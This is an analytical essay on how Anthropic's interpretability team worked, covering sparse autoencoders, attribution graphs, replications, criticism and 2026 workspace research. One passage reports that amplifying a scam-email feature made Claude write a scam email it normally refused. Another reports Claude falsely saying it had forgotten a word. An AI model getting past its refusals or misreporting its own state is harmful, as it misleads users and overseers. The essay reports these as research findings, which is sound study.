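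Anthropic published outside responses to the 2026 workspace paper separately, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It invited experts to give independent perspectives, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired much of the paper. They know the theory very well, but they also have a stake in work that applies it to a new subject.

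Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they exchanged several rounds of comments with Lindsey in late May and early June, about a month before the paper they were commenting on was published. That paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions. They use a different typeface for passages about findings that came after their first draft, so readers can see some of what was new. They are not among the paper's 16 authors, but their commentary gives them public credit for a kind of work that journal reviewers usually do anonymously.

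## What did the arrangement speed up, and what did it slow down?

The papers' contribution statements list who did the work, but they don't show whether mixing roles made it faster. No controlled comparison exists. One would require two similar teams with the same question, models and computing power, only one of which mixed its roles. The next best approach is to follow one line of the team's research and compare its pace with that of other groups.

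The line of work that began with *Toy Models of Superposition* took about 30 months to reach attribution graphs.

| Date | Models studied | Largest dictionary | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Toy models | None | Networks can represent more features than they have neurons |
| October 2023 | One layer, 512 neurons | 131,072 features | Sparse autoencoders can separate overlapping features |
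| January 2024 | Eight layers | Not given | The method also finds features in a deeper model |
| May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million features | The method works on a commercial model |
| March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million features | Researchers can partly trace how features lead to an answer |

### A year with several dead ends

After *Toy Models of Superposition*, the team knew that superposition could arise in a network, but not how to undo it. The team had three options: train models without superposition, use dictionary learning on ordinary models, or combine the two. Bricken and colleagues explored all three over the next year.

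The team first tried dictionary learning on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, which looked easier than language. Anthropic described this attempt in January 2024. The networks had one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons, and many of the features matched a particular way of drawing a digit. But the team couldn't tell whether the networks used these features or whether the method had just grouped similar drawings together. It had hoped that the reconstruction error would level off at some number of features, which would have suggested that it had found them all. The error didn't level off, and the team switched to language models.

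The established algorithms for dictionary learning tended to overfit, or match the training data too closely, and Bricken and colleagues worried that some might also be "too strong". Recovering many features exactly from a smaller number of neurons is an extremely hard computational problem, and the language model itself certainly isn't solving it, so a strong algorithm might find features that the model can't use. A sparse autoencoder is weaker, does much the same arithmetic as a layer of the model, and can learn from billions of examples. The team therefore had both a theoretical and a practical reason to choose it, and somebody who knew only the practical side might have looked for a stronger algorithm.

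In October 2023, results on a one-layer model showed that the method could work. Templeton and colleagues later wrote that their major concern at the time was whether it would scale to state-of-the-art models. If it didn't, it would be of little practical use for AI safety, so the team made scaling a priority.

### From one layer to a commercial model

By January 2024 the team had features from an eight-layer model. Those in the last layer resembled the one-layer model's features, and often responded to a single token and predicted a plausible next one. Layers 4 to 6 had more abstract features, such as ones for violence, body language and conflict between people. The team had searched for features relevant to safety, so its list was not a random sample, and it said it was only moderately confident in the labels. It had also started on models with billions of parameters, where it found features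 that each responded to one concept, such as uniqueness, in many languages.

This was quick progress for the three months after the one-layer paper, though some of the work probably began before it came out. The work also revealed an engineering problem. In very large autoencoders, more than half of the features could end up dead despite the resampling method from 2023. The team introduced a replacement called Ghost Grads, which pushed dead features towards whatever the live ones did not capture, but roughly doubled the computing needed for training.

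Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with different numbers of features and training steps before paying for a much larger one. The loss fell roughly as a power law, meaning that each doubling of computing power lowered it by about the same percentage. They used these trends to estimate the benefit of an expensive run before starting it and to choose its settings.

The largest run still wasted a lot of its capacity. About 65% of its 34 million features were dead, compared with 35% in a dictionary of 4 million. The larger dictionary therefore had about 11.7 million live features and the smaller one about 2.7 million, a 4.3-fold increase from eight times as many features.

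The live features were good enough to justify the next project. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. When Templeton and colleagues raised a feature for scam emails to ten times its normal maximum, Claude wrote a scam email it would otherwise have refused to write. But they acknowledged having no rigorous way to judge whether the features captured the model's actual computations. The team had to trace the connections between features to find out how the model used them.

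### What the team built for attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Compared with giving each layer its own dictionary, this multiplies the data the GPUs have to exchange by the number of layers. The team also needed a program to compute the graphs, another to prune them and a display for reading them. Pruning typically left about one node in ten and about one connection in 500.

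With these tools, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. They gave it a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing them and activating a feature for "green" changed the likely last word, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. The method may have missed such features in the rest, or the model may not always plan.

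The new method also explained less than the team's older work in some cases. Suppose a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and its attribution graph links this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The team had explained that step in small models in 2021, when it discovered induction heads. The graphs leave it out because they treat the model's attention as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this could be seen as "a kind of regression".

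### Other groups were close behind, or ahead

Lee Sharkey and his collaborators published an interim report on sparse autoencoders in December 2022, ten months before Anthropic's one-layer paper. Hoagy Cunningham and four co-authors, including Sharkey, applied the method to language models in a manuscript that appeared a few weeks before Anthropic's. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that this work was independent. Neel Nanda then replicated the core result on his own.

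The basic method evidently didn't need a large company. But these results aren't evidence against mixing roles, because very small groups usually have to mix them. Nanda couldn't have handed the training code to an engineer and kept the interpretation for himself. Anthropic's arrangement looks like an attempt to keep a small group's habits as the work grows.

Work on transcoders, which later became the basis of attribution graphs, passed back and forth between Anthropic and outside researchers. Unlike an autoencoder, a transcoder takes the input to a layer of neurons and predicts the layer's output from a few features. In January 2024 Anthropic reported that transcoders produced interpretable features and would make circuits much easier to analyse. It couldn't yet tell whether the features were better or worse than an autoencoder's.

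Five months later Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, worked the idea out in detail. For two features in different layers, acting on the same token, they calculated the direct influence of the earlier feature on the later one as

z × (d · e).

Here z is the strength of the earlier feature on this token, d is the direction it writes, and e is the direction the later feature reads. For example, let d = (0.6, 0.8) and e = (1, 0.5). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. If z is 3, the earlier feature contributes 3 to the later one. On another text z might be 0, and the earlier feature would contribute nothing, but the connection between the two features would still be 1. A researcher can therefore calculate the connection once, without running any text through the model. This doesn't work with autoencoders,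 because the original neurons lie between the two features and their effect changes with the text.

Dunefsky and colleagues also checked whether transcoder features were harder to understand than autoencoder features. They rated 50 of each, mixed together, without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. The difference is too small to show that transcoders are better, but it suggests that they are not much worse.

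The largest model in the study had 1.4 billion parameters, and Yale University provided the computing power. Dunefsky and colleagues thank Joshua Batson of Anthropic for a conversation that first inspired them to investigate transcoders. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues wrote that their graphs used essentially the same core logic as those of Dunefsky and colleagues. Ameisen and colleagues extended it to features that write to several layers, and added better pruning and a more powerful display. So the central calculation for Anthropic's best-known interpretability result had already appeared in a paper by three outsiders.

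Large laboratories also kept pace. OpenAI published a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 in June 2024, about two weeks after the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models, that summer. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, cites the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 as examples of autoencoders finding interesting features in commercial models.

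### How much was due to mixed roles?

The simplest explanation for the results on Claude is that only Anthropic had access to the model's parameters. It doesn't release them, so nobody else could have trained a dictionary on Claude. Templeton and colleagues also withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, for safety and competitive reasons, so outsiders can't work out what the experiment should have cost. OpenAI also had a large model and the computing power to study it, but how its researchers divided the work is unclear, so their success doesn't show whether mixed roles mattered.

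Computing power is a less convincing explanation for the lead on attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the time needed to train cross-layer transcoders for two of Google's public models, in hours on an H100, a GPU common in AI research. The table also gives a price, assuming an H100 rents for $3 an hour.

| Public model | Features | Training time on one H100 | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
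| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2 million | 210 hours | $630 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 5 million | 3,844 hours | about $11,500 |

These estimates leave out failed runs, storage and the time spent writing the code. Even so, many university groups could afford the smaller run, but they lacked software. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four steps: training the dictionaries, finding the circuit, displaying it, and testing it by changing features. There were many software libraries for the first step but only one for finding circuits, and the existing tools didn't all work together. As a result, many researchers studied features but few assembled them into circuits.

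Mixed roles probably helped most here. A person who has to find a circuit, read it and test it will notice when one program's output doesn't fit the next, and can fix either program. Most of the main contributors to the *Biology* paper already had experience of both building tools and analysing features. Still, a team of specialists who talked every day might have caught and fixed the same problems. The evidence is stronger for making one team responsible for all four steps than for having each member do several of them.

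### Where the time went

The team usually built only what it needed, and this later slowed it down, most clearly when its makeshift shuffling code eventually took days to run. People may have needed less shuffling than they thought. Ameisen and colleagues found that their transcoders performed significantly worse without it. In the joint report, however, Lindsey and colleagues say that leaving it out made training less stable but had little effect on the final result. The experiments may have differed in model or batch size. Whether shuffling is needed matters a good deal to small groups, because storing a billion tokens' worth of activations from every layer of a one-billion-parameter model takes more than 130 terabytes.

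The team also left some specialised engineering undone. Only a few hundred of a transcoder's millions of features are active on any token, so skipping the rest can save a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues calculated that this could reduce the arithmetic by a factor of up to half the number of layers, or about nine for their 18-layer model, but they had not implemented it. OpenAI had already written such code for its own autoencoders, and Google DeepMind wrote a version for its own software.

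EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, timed several such programs on the same calculation. The fastest took 0.84 seconds and the slowest 8.35. Choosing the right one is a job for someone who likes making code fast, and a team that prefers generalists may not do it. But the team finished its project without this optimisation, so skipping it may have been the right decision.

The major papers in this line of work came out about 13, 7.5 and 10 months apart. Part of that time went into writing and design. The 2023 paper came with a browsable display of every feature from 90 dictionaries. In March 2025 the team published two long papers with interactive graphs on the same day, and a plain-language summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. Researchers who also build the figures have less time for new experiments. But the team used much of the same display software in its own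 analysis, so work on the figures also helped the research. Anthropic has not published how long each part took.

### Short notes between the long papers

The team addresses these gaps with informal notes in *Circuits Updates*. The notes include early results from work that may become a paper and minor points that are unlikely to become one. Researchers can publish a note without preparing a long article or waiting until they are sure of the result.

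The January 2024 collection, for example, made the eight-layer and multilingual features public four months before the Sonnet paper. It also included the account of the failed work on handwritten digits, which might never have appeared otherwise, and a list of open problems that the team wanted outsiders to try. Its note on the team's experiments with transcoders appeared 14 months before the papers on attribution graphs. The note may have helped Dunefsky and colleagues, who cite it but credit the conversation with Batson for their interest.

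Publishing early also means publishing some advice that soon changes. The January note recommended Ghost Grads as working significantly better than resampling. Anthropic later added a warning that its views had changed and referred readers to its March update. A group that rebuilt its training code around the January note could have wasted several weeks. With a conventional paper, the recommendation might have taken much longer to appear, and the correction even longer.

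The updates have been less frequent than monthly, which is how Anthropic described them in August 2025. Even if all 19 collections had appeared between January 2024 and July 2026, the average would be fewer than two every three months.

### Nine weeks until outsiders had the tools

In March 2025 the team published its method for making attribution graphs, guidance on training the transcoders, and the code for the display. It did not publish a program for computing the graphs, and no public version existed when Hanna and Piotrowski began writing one.

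They were Anthropic Fellows, in a programme where the company's researchers mentor people on research projects, and their mentors were Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the result on 29 May, 63 days after the papers. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built a web version so that people could make graphs without writing code.

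Hanna and colleagues had to make the software run on much less powerful hardware than Anthropic's. A model's transcoders can take up far more memory than the model itself, so the program keeps most of their parameters on disk and loads them only when needed. It can find circuits in models with up to 14 billion parameters on a single GPU, whereas earlier open-source work had stopped at 2 billion. Users need to supply only one prompt, instead of the set of examples and the scoring method that earlier tools required.

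The public tool came from a fairly conventional division of labour. Anthropic supplied the method, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project had trained the transcoders for the Gemma model, the two fellows wrote the library, and Decode Research handled the website. Nine weeks is a short time for that much coordination. Specialists in this field can evidently work quickly once someone has shown that a method works and described it in detail.

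EleutherAI released its own version as a separate library, and Goodfire built one for internal use. On 6 August 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced the joint report on all this work. By then, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

The replications supported many of the original findings. Like Claude 3.5 Haiku, the small model Gemma 2 2B reached "Austin" from the prompt about Dallas both through features for Texas and through a direct shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues say in the joint report that findings on small models were often less "exciting" than those on Haiku. They also confirm that cross-layer transcoders generally work better than separate ones for each layer, but not dramatically so, which means researchers with less computing power can use the separate ones without losing too much.

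Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examined a behaviour that other researchers had already explained, which made for a harder test. GPT-2 was given a sentence about a war that lasted from 1711 to some later year in the same century, and had to complete the year. The graph contained sensible features, including one that promoted numbers above 11 when the starting year ended in a number close to 11, but also one that promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. The resulting explanation differed somewhat from the earlier one, partly because many of the features responded only to a narrow range of years.

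The joint report describes a similar problem with addition. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs of the same task contain something like a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of digits. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders "shatter" the geometric structure, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its shape. Members of the team helped write this criticism, but so did people from four other organisations who had used the method.

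Outsiders have since worked on the method's other gaps. Neuronpedia now hosts a tool from OpenMOSS, another research group, whose graphs include attention, the part of the computation missing from Anthropic's graph of the Aunt Sally example.

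## How much room was left for conceptual work?

Anthropic's team began exploring dictionary learning after *Toy Models of Superposition* in 2022, and by 2025 it had training code, storage and displays designed around the method. A team in that position has good reasons to continue, because experiments are easier to run on the existing pipeline and the training loss gives everyone a number to improve. A different theory of what a feature is has neither advantage, so it may never be properly tested.

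Mixing roles could make this better or worse. Someone who both trains dictionaries and reads features may notice when the metric improves but the features don't. But the people best placed to question the method also spent a year making it run, which may make them less willing to question it.

### Improving a number that isn't the goal

At the end of *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues wrote that much of the field's agenda would now depend on a "difficult engineering and scaling problem". This assumes that the conceptual question is mostly settled and the remaining work is to do the same thing at a larger scale. They were less confident elsewhere in the discussion, describing themselves as "wandering in the dark" to some extent because they had no systematic way of recognising good features.

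Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their training objective, which combines accuracy with sparsity, was only a proxy for interpretability. They still didn't know how to balance accuracy against sparsity, or how to tell whether they had done it well. They could study precisely how to lower the loss, but they didn't know whether a lower loss meant more interpretable results.

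A problem called shrinkage shows how the two can come apart. The usual penalty makes an autoencoder underestimate how strongly features are active. Suppose one feature has a true strength of x, and the autoencoder assigns it a strength of f. Training minimises

(x − f)² + λf,

which is smallest when f = x − λ/2. If x is 5 and λ is 2, the autoencoder settles on 4. The team tried a penalty that levels off as the strength grows, so that strong features are no longer pulled down so much. Its proxy measurements improved, but the features became less interpretable, and the team didn't know why. If it had judged the change by the measurements alone, it would presumably have adopted it.

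Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They expected that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing than training the model. They wrote that scaling up that far was untenable and that the field had to find significantly more efficient algorithms.

So within a year, the team had gone from expecting an engineering problem to saying that engineering alone wouldn't solve it.

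### Outside criticism, and the replies

Critics outside Anthropic objected as soon as the Sonnet paper appeared in May 2024. They found the experiments interesting but argued that Anthropic had chosen the examples because they worked. They said a fairer test would be to choose a list of changes to the model's behaviour in advance, make them using the autoencoder, and compare the results with those of methods that needed fewer resources. If Anthropic really wanted interpretability to make models safer, they argued, it should show that the method was competitive at something practical.

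The paper supports part of this criticism. In one example, Claude had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Features for Bryant, Los Angeles, the Lakers, California and capitals all contributed to the answer, "Sacramento". Templeton and colleagues called the example "somewhat cherry-picked", and on some other prompts they found only features for the input or the output, with no interesting steps in between. They also wrote that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety.

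They did make one comparison with a method that needs less compute. For a few concepts, they took the examples they had used to find a feature and subtracted the model's average activity on the negative examples from its average activity on the positive ones. This gives a direction for the concept without training a dictionary. They couldn't interpret any of these directions from the text that activated them most. In most cases, adding the direction to the model's activations also didn't change its behaviour as expected, even where the dictionary feature worked. However, they used very few examples, which favours the dictionary because it has already learned from a large amount of text.

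In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, published a test that critics had been asking for. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training examples. A linear probe, a single direction fitted to labelled examples, did very well. Probes restricted to a few sparse autoencoder features did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

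The two comparisons don't contradict each other, because Templeton and colleagues had only a handful of examples per concept, while DeepMind had a proper labelled data set. A probe is probably the better choice for anyone who knows what they are looking for and can label enough examples. Anthropic's team had already compared the same two approaches for detecting harmful content in a preliminary note of October 2024.

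The best reply to DeepMind's result is that a dictionary is also meant to find things nobody thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word. Claude said it had, though a model can't forget a word that is still in its input. Among the active features, they noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they raised it to twice its normal maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. They say they might not have predicted this feature, and someone has to predict a feature before building a probe for it. This is a real advantage for exploration, but an exploratory tool is much less than what was promised in the 2023 agenda.

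The January 2025 open-problems review by Sharkey and colleagues went further into the theory. They objected that even a very large dictionary loses a lot of what the model uses. When OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with its autoencoder's approximation, the model performed only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. Sharkey and colleagues also pointed out that dictionary learning describes activations, while the mechanisms that produce them are in the network's weights. They added that the method assumes features are directions without explaining why some directions lie close together.

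Two members of Anthropic's team co-wrote that review, so at least some of the people scaling up the method were also thinking about its foundations.

### What scaling did to the theory

*Towards Monosemanticity* is a good counterexample to the simplest worry, that engineering displaces ideas, because its larger experiments undermined part of the team's theory.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, features repelled each other and ended up roughly evenly spaced. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same small language model and found clusters instead. A single feature responded to base64-encoded data in the dictionary of 512 features, but three did with 4,096 and many more with 16,384, a pattern they call feature splitting.

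The three base64 features looked redundant, but two were soon explained. One responded more to letters and the other to digits. Their predictions were almost the same, except that the digit feature made another digit much less likely. This makes sense because the model reads two adjacent digits as one token, so a single-digit token is usually followed by something else.

The third feature had no obvious rule. The researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces, and this clue led them to find that it responded to base64 that contained readable text. It's hard to imagine anyone listing that distinction in advance, or seeing it without knowing some programming.

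Bricken and colleagues suspected that features cluster mainly because they have similar effects on the output. For example, all three base64 features make more base64 text likely, so their directions can be close together without causing much confusion. *Toy Models of Superposition* was correct about the networks it studied, but those networks were too simple to have comparable shared effects.

The larger dictionaries also contained hundreds of features for the word "the", such as "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics. The team had expected one feature for the word and another for the subject. A combined feature might help the model predict the next word more accurately. Suppose "Lagrangian" should get a score of 5 after "the" in a physics text, but no more than 1 after "the" elsewhere or after other words in physics. With only the two separate features, the model adds their contributions,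 so the score can't exceed 2. A feature for "the" in physics can supply the missing 3.

Bricken and colleagues thought this was probably part of the explanation. The other possibility was that their sparsity penalty had produced the combined features, because the penalty is lower when a token is described with one feature instead of two. Someone who knew only the theory might assume the features reflected the model, while someone who only trained dictionaries might not care whether they did. Mixing the roles at Anthropic at least exposed the same people to both considerations.

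These results also changed the question that scaling was supposed to answer, because if features keep splitting, there may be no correct number of them. Bricken and colleagues were fairly relaxed about this and suggested that a small dictionary can summarize a larger one. But if there is no correct number, "finding all the features" is a poorly defined goal that no amount of computing would achieve.

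### Theory continued in shorter pieces

The team kept publishing theory while it scaled up, usually in notes. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a note from March 2023, is about the vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. According to the team's theory, the individual coordinates of this vector should have no special significance, but measurements showed that some did. The theory described the network correctly but left out the training algorithm, Adam, which adjusts the size of its steps separately for each coordinate and which Anthropic provisionally identified as the cause.

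Two later pieces concern problems that scaling had made more pressing. One of them, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (July 2025), is about apparent connections between unrelated features. Features that share neurons can have directions that line up slightly by accident, which makes them look weakly connected. One connection of 0.01 is easy to ignore, but a hundred of them pushing the same way add up to 1, which could be as large as a real connection. Templeton and colleagues had already warned that this might become a major obstacle to understanding circuits.

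*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (October 2025) is about a counting task, and Anthropic says it found geometric structure underlying the mechanism. A manifold here is a curve or surface in the activations along which a quantity, such as the length of a line of text, can vary smoothly. Bricken and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that manifolds might exist and might explain why features kept splitting.

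To see why this matters for dictionary learning, suppose a model represents a quantity as a point on a circle of radius 1, and the dictionary describes each point with the single closest feature.

| Features spaced around the circle | Largest angle to the nearest feature | Largest squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30° | 0.25 |
| 60 | 3° | 0.0027 |

The larger dictionary is far more accurate, which would look like clear progress, but it uses 60 items to describe one quantity. Someone reading the items one at a time could miss the circle. The team would learn more from one good picture of the activations than from another tenfold increase in features.

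The team also examined how transcoders can go wrong, in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, about four months after releasing the attribution graphs that rely on them. In Anthropic's July 2025 notes, Chris Olah revisited the team's first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, in terms of features. The team had no way to extract features when it wrote that paper, but engineering work had since provided one.

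The team also kept working on how to measure interpretability. In Anthropic's August 2024 notes, Jack Lindsey, Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly described ways to evaluate how interpretable dictionary features were. Conerly had mostly worked on infrastructure and algorithms, so scientists weren't the only ones working on this question either. These evaluations are still proxies for interpretability, but they are closer to it than the training loss is.

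### Emotions, explanations in words, and a workspace

By late 2025 the team was asking questions that sound more like psychology than signal processing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), first published on the team's website in October 2025, tests whether models can report on their own internal states. The researchers added an activation pattern for a known concept to the model and then asked the model what it noticed. Because they knew what they had added, they could check the answer. The basic test doesn't require a dictionary of learned features. The researchers concluded that modern models have at least a limited, functional form of introspective awareness.

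Three papers from 2026 depart from dictionary learning in different ways.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started from the observation that language models sometimes appear to react emotionally. They looked for the cause in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found internal representations of emotion concepts that influence its output. Anthropic's plain-language introduction, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), suggests that training a model to act as a character with human-like traits could lead it to develop machinery that emulates parts of human psychology. The study differs from earlier work mostly in its question. The researchers still looked for meaningful patterns in activations, but they chose the subject because of how the model behaved and did not aim to list all its features.

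*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the list of features with ordinary text. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Anthropic trains the two together and scores them on how close the recovered activation is to the original. The descriptions are uninformative at first but improve along with the score during training.

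This method greatly changes what a person reads but changes the logic only slightly. A sparse autoencoder forces the activation through a few active features, while this method forces it through a paragraph. Both reward accurate reconstruction, so the old worry about proxies still applies. A fluent explanation could contain the information the second model needs and still mislead a human reader. This problem might even be harder to notice than a strange feature, because a wrong sentence often seems plausible.

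The biggest departure is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It borrows a theory from neuroscience in which the brain puts a small amount of information in a shared workspace that many specialised processes can read. To find out whether a language model has anything similar, the researchers looked for representations of words that the model is ready to output, whether or not it ever does.

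Their method, the Jacobian lens, doesn't train a dictionary. For each layer ℓ, it estimates how a small change in the activation h would affect the model's final layer at the same position and all later ones. It averages this over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

J_ℓ is a matrix, so multiplying an activation by it gives an estimate of what that activation tends to contribute to the final layer. The model's own output matrix, W_U, then converts the result into a score for every token:

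scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here "norm" rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into proportions. The averaging matters because a single prompt would not separate what the model is generally ready to output from what it is about to output. Each direction comes with a word attached, so nobody has to read examples to label it. However, the basic method misses concepts that need more than one token.

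In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think about 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through, the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither word appeared in the output. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. It was about to answer "Soccer", but when the researchers swapped the directions for soccer and rugby, it answered "Rugby".

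They then split each concept's representation into a sum of a few of these word directions and a remainder. The sum contained only about 6 or 7% of the variation, but swapping it moved the new word into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Using the word directions themselves raised this to 88%. So the small part seems to have a special role in what the model can report.

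Anthropic says that when it stopped Claude from using this workspace, the model still conversed normally and recalled simple facts, but lost the abilities that depend on more complex thinking. The researchers also showed that Claude can use the same workspace content for different purposes, such as using "France" to find either the country's capital or its currency.

The paper keeps the earlier theory that concepts are directions, and describes an activation as a sparse sum of them, usually no more than 25 at a time. It no longer has to learn the directions, because the list comes from the model's vocabulary. Most of the model's representations lie outside the workspace, and describing them would still require something like dictionary learning. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with the brain has limits. A language model has no clearly separate input processors, and its workspace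 doesn't broadcast through feedback loops within a single pass.

Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the theory, call the discovery a "reportable subframe", a more cautious phrase than "global workspace". It still describes the mathematical finding but leaves the question about consciousness open.

None of this work required the team to separate thinkers from builders. Adam Pearce, who had built much of the feature display for the 2024 paper, is an author on all three of these 2026 papers. Tom Henighan and Craig Citro, who had also built tools, are authors on the emotions paper. But the bylines don't show who thought of the main ideas.

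Dictionary learning continued alongside these projects, and the autoencoders in Anthropic's June 2026 notes average over a whole turn of conversation.

### Counting the team's output

Individual papers can support almost any story about the team, so this section counts its publications as a whole. It sorts them into three groups, using the one-line summaries in Anthropic's feed for the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. An item is conceptual if its summary is mainly about how models represent or compute something, or about how to do interpretability research. It counts as scaling if the main point is that an existing method works on a larger model. The third group is for items that mainly present a method, a comparison of methods or a piece of software. The count leaves out exercises, videos, two cross-posts from another Anthropic website and the older articles from *Distill*.

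| Year | Conceptual | Scaling | Tools and methods | Collections of short notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (December) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2022 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2024 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 2025 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 2026 (to 6 July) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Scaling up may have temporarily left less room for conceptual work. In 2024, when the team was scaling up most intensively, its only separate conceptual item was *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an essay arguing that interpretability may depend more on qualitative work than other fields do. In 2025, conceptual items were again the largest group.

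The count is a crude measure of how the team spent its time, because a short essay counts as much as a paper that took 26 people most of a year. Some items could also easily have been classified differently. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* counts as conceptual because its summary is about Claude's internal mechanisms, but it also extended the team's methods to a commercial model. An update on attention could count as methods work. Reclassifying both would reduce the conceptual items for 2025 from six out of ten to four, and the apparent recovery would look weaker.

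The collections of notes are a bigger problem, because each can contain several kinds of work. The one for July 2024 included pieces on linear representations and on "dark matter", the part of a model's activity that dictionaries don't capture. Conceptual work therefore continued in 2024, but much of it moved into a format where the team could publish an idea without developing it far. Whether that is a loss depends on how many of those ideas deserved a full paper, and we can't judge that from the notes.

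### Do small or flat teams have more new ideas?

Research on other scientific teams gives some idea of what to expect. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They found that smaller teams tended to introduce new ideas, while larger teams tended to develop existing ones.

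They measured this through citations. If later papers cite a work but not the earlier work it built on, it has probably changed the direction of research. If they cite both, it has probably added to what was already there. The score is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c),

where a is the number of later papers that cite only the new work, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only its sources. If a is 60, b is 20 and c is 120, then D is 0.2.

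Other researchers dispute this measure. Reference lists have grown longer, so more papers will cite any given set of sources. If c rises from 120 to 320 in the example, D falls to 0.1, although nothing about the new work has changed. Alexander Petersen and colleagues raised this problem and, when they reanalysed the data, also questioned the relationship with team size. Missing data can instead raise the score. If a database has no references for a paper, b and c are both zero, and the paper scores 1, the maximum, as long as it has any citations. Vincent Holst and colleagues showed how much such gaps affected a later study, which had used the same measure to argue that science was becoming less disruptive.

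The finding is hard to apply to Anthropic. The main papers of 2023 to 2025 have 24 to 27 authors, and the three from 2026 have 16 or 20. All of these are large teams by the standards of most sciences, so the difference may not mean much. The team also credits people generously, and in either case three or four people could have developed the central idea. Citation scores wouldn't settle whether the finding applies, because the 2026 papers are too new and the earlier ones spent years on a website that citation databases may cover badly.

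Fengli Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) studied roles more directly in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*. They used nearly 90,000 authors' reports of their contributions to papers, counting people who directed and presented the research as leaders, and people who mainly collected data, did analysis or joined discussions as support. They then estimated the proportion of leaders for about 16 million other papers. Teams with a higher proportion produced more novel work and had more long-term influence, while hierarchical teams, which had a lower proportion, more often developed existing ideas and had more short-term influence. The pattern held when they compared the same person's work across teams of the same size, so it can't be explained only by original people preferring flat teams.

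Anthropic's contribution statements allow a rough comparison, since drafting a paper is part of presenting the research. The share of authors who drafted text rose from 21% for *Towards Monosemanticity* to 38% for *Scaling Monosemanticity*. By this measure, the team became flatter as it scaled up. The comparison covers only two papers and leaves out people who helped choose the research direction but didn't draft text.

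A team can mix roles without being flat. Everybody could write code and interpret results while one person decides what to study, and Xu and colleagues would call that team hierarchical. In Anthropic's advertisements, the technical lead is responsible for the research direction, so the team may be more hierarchical in choosing questions than in answering them.
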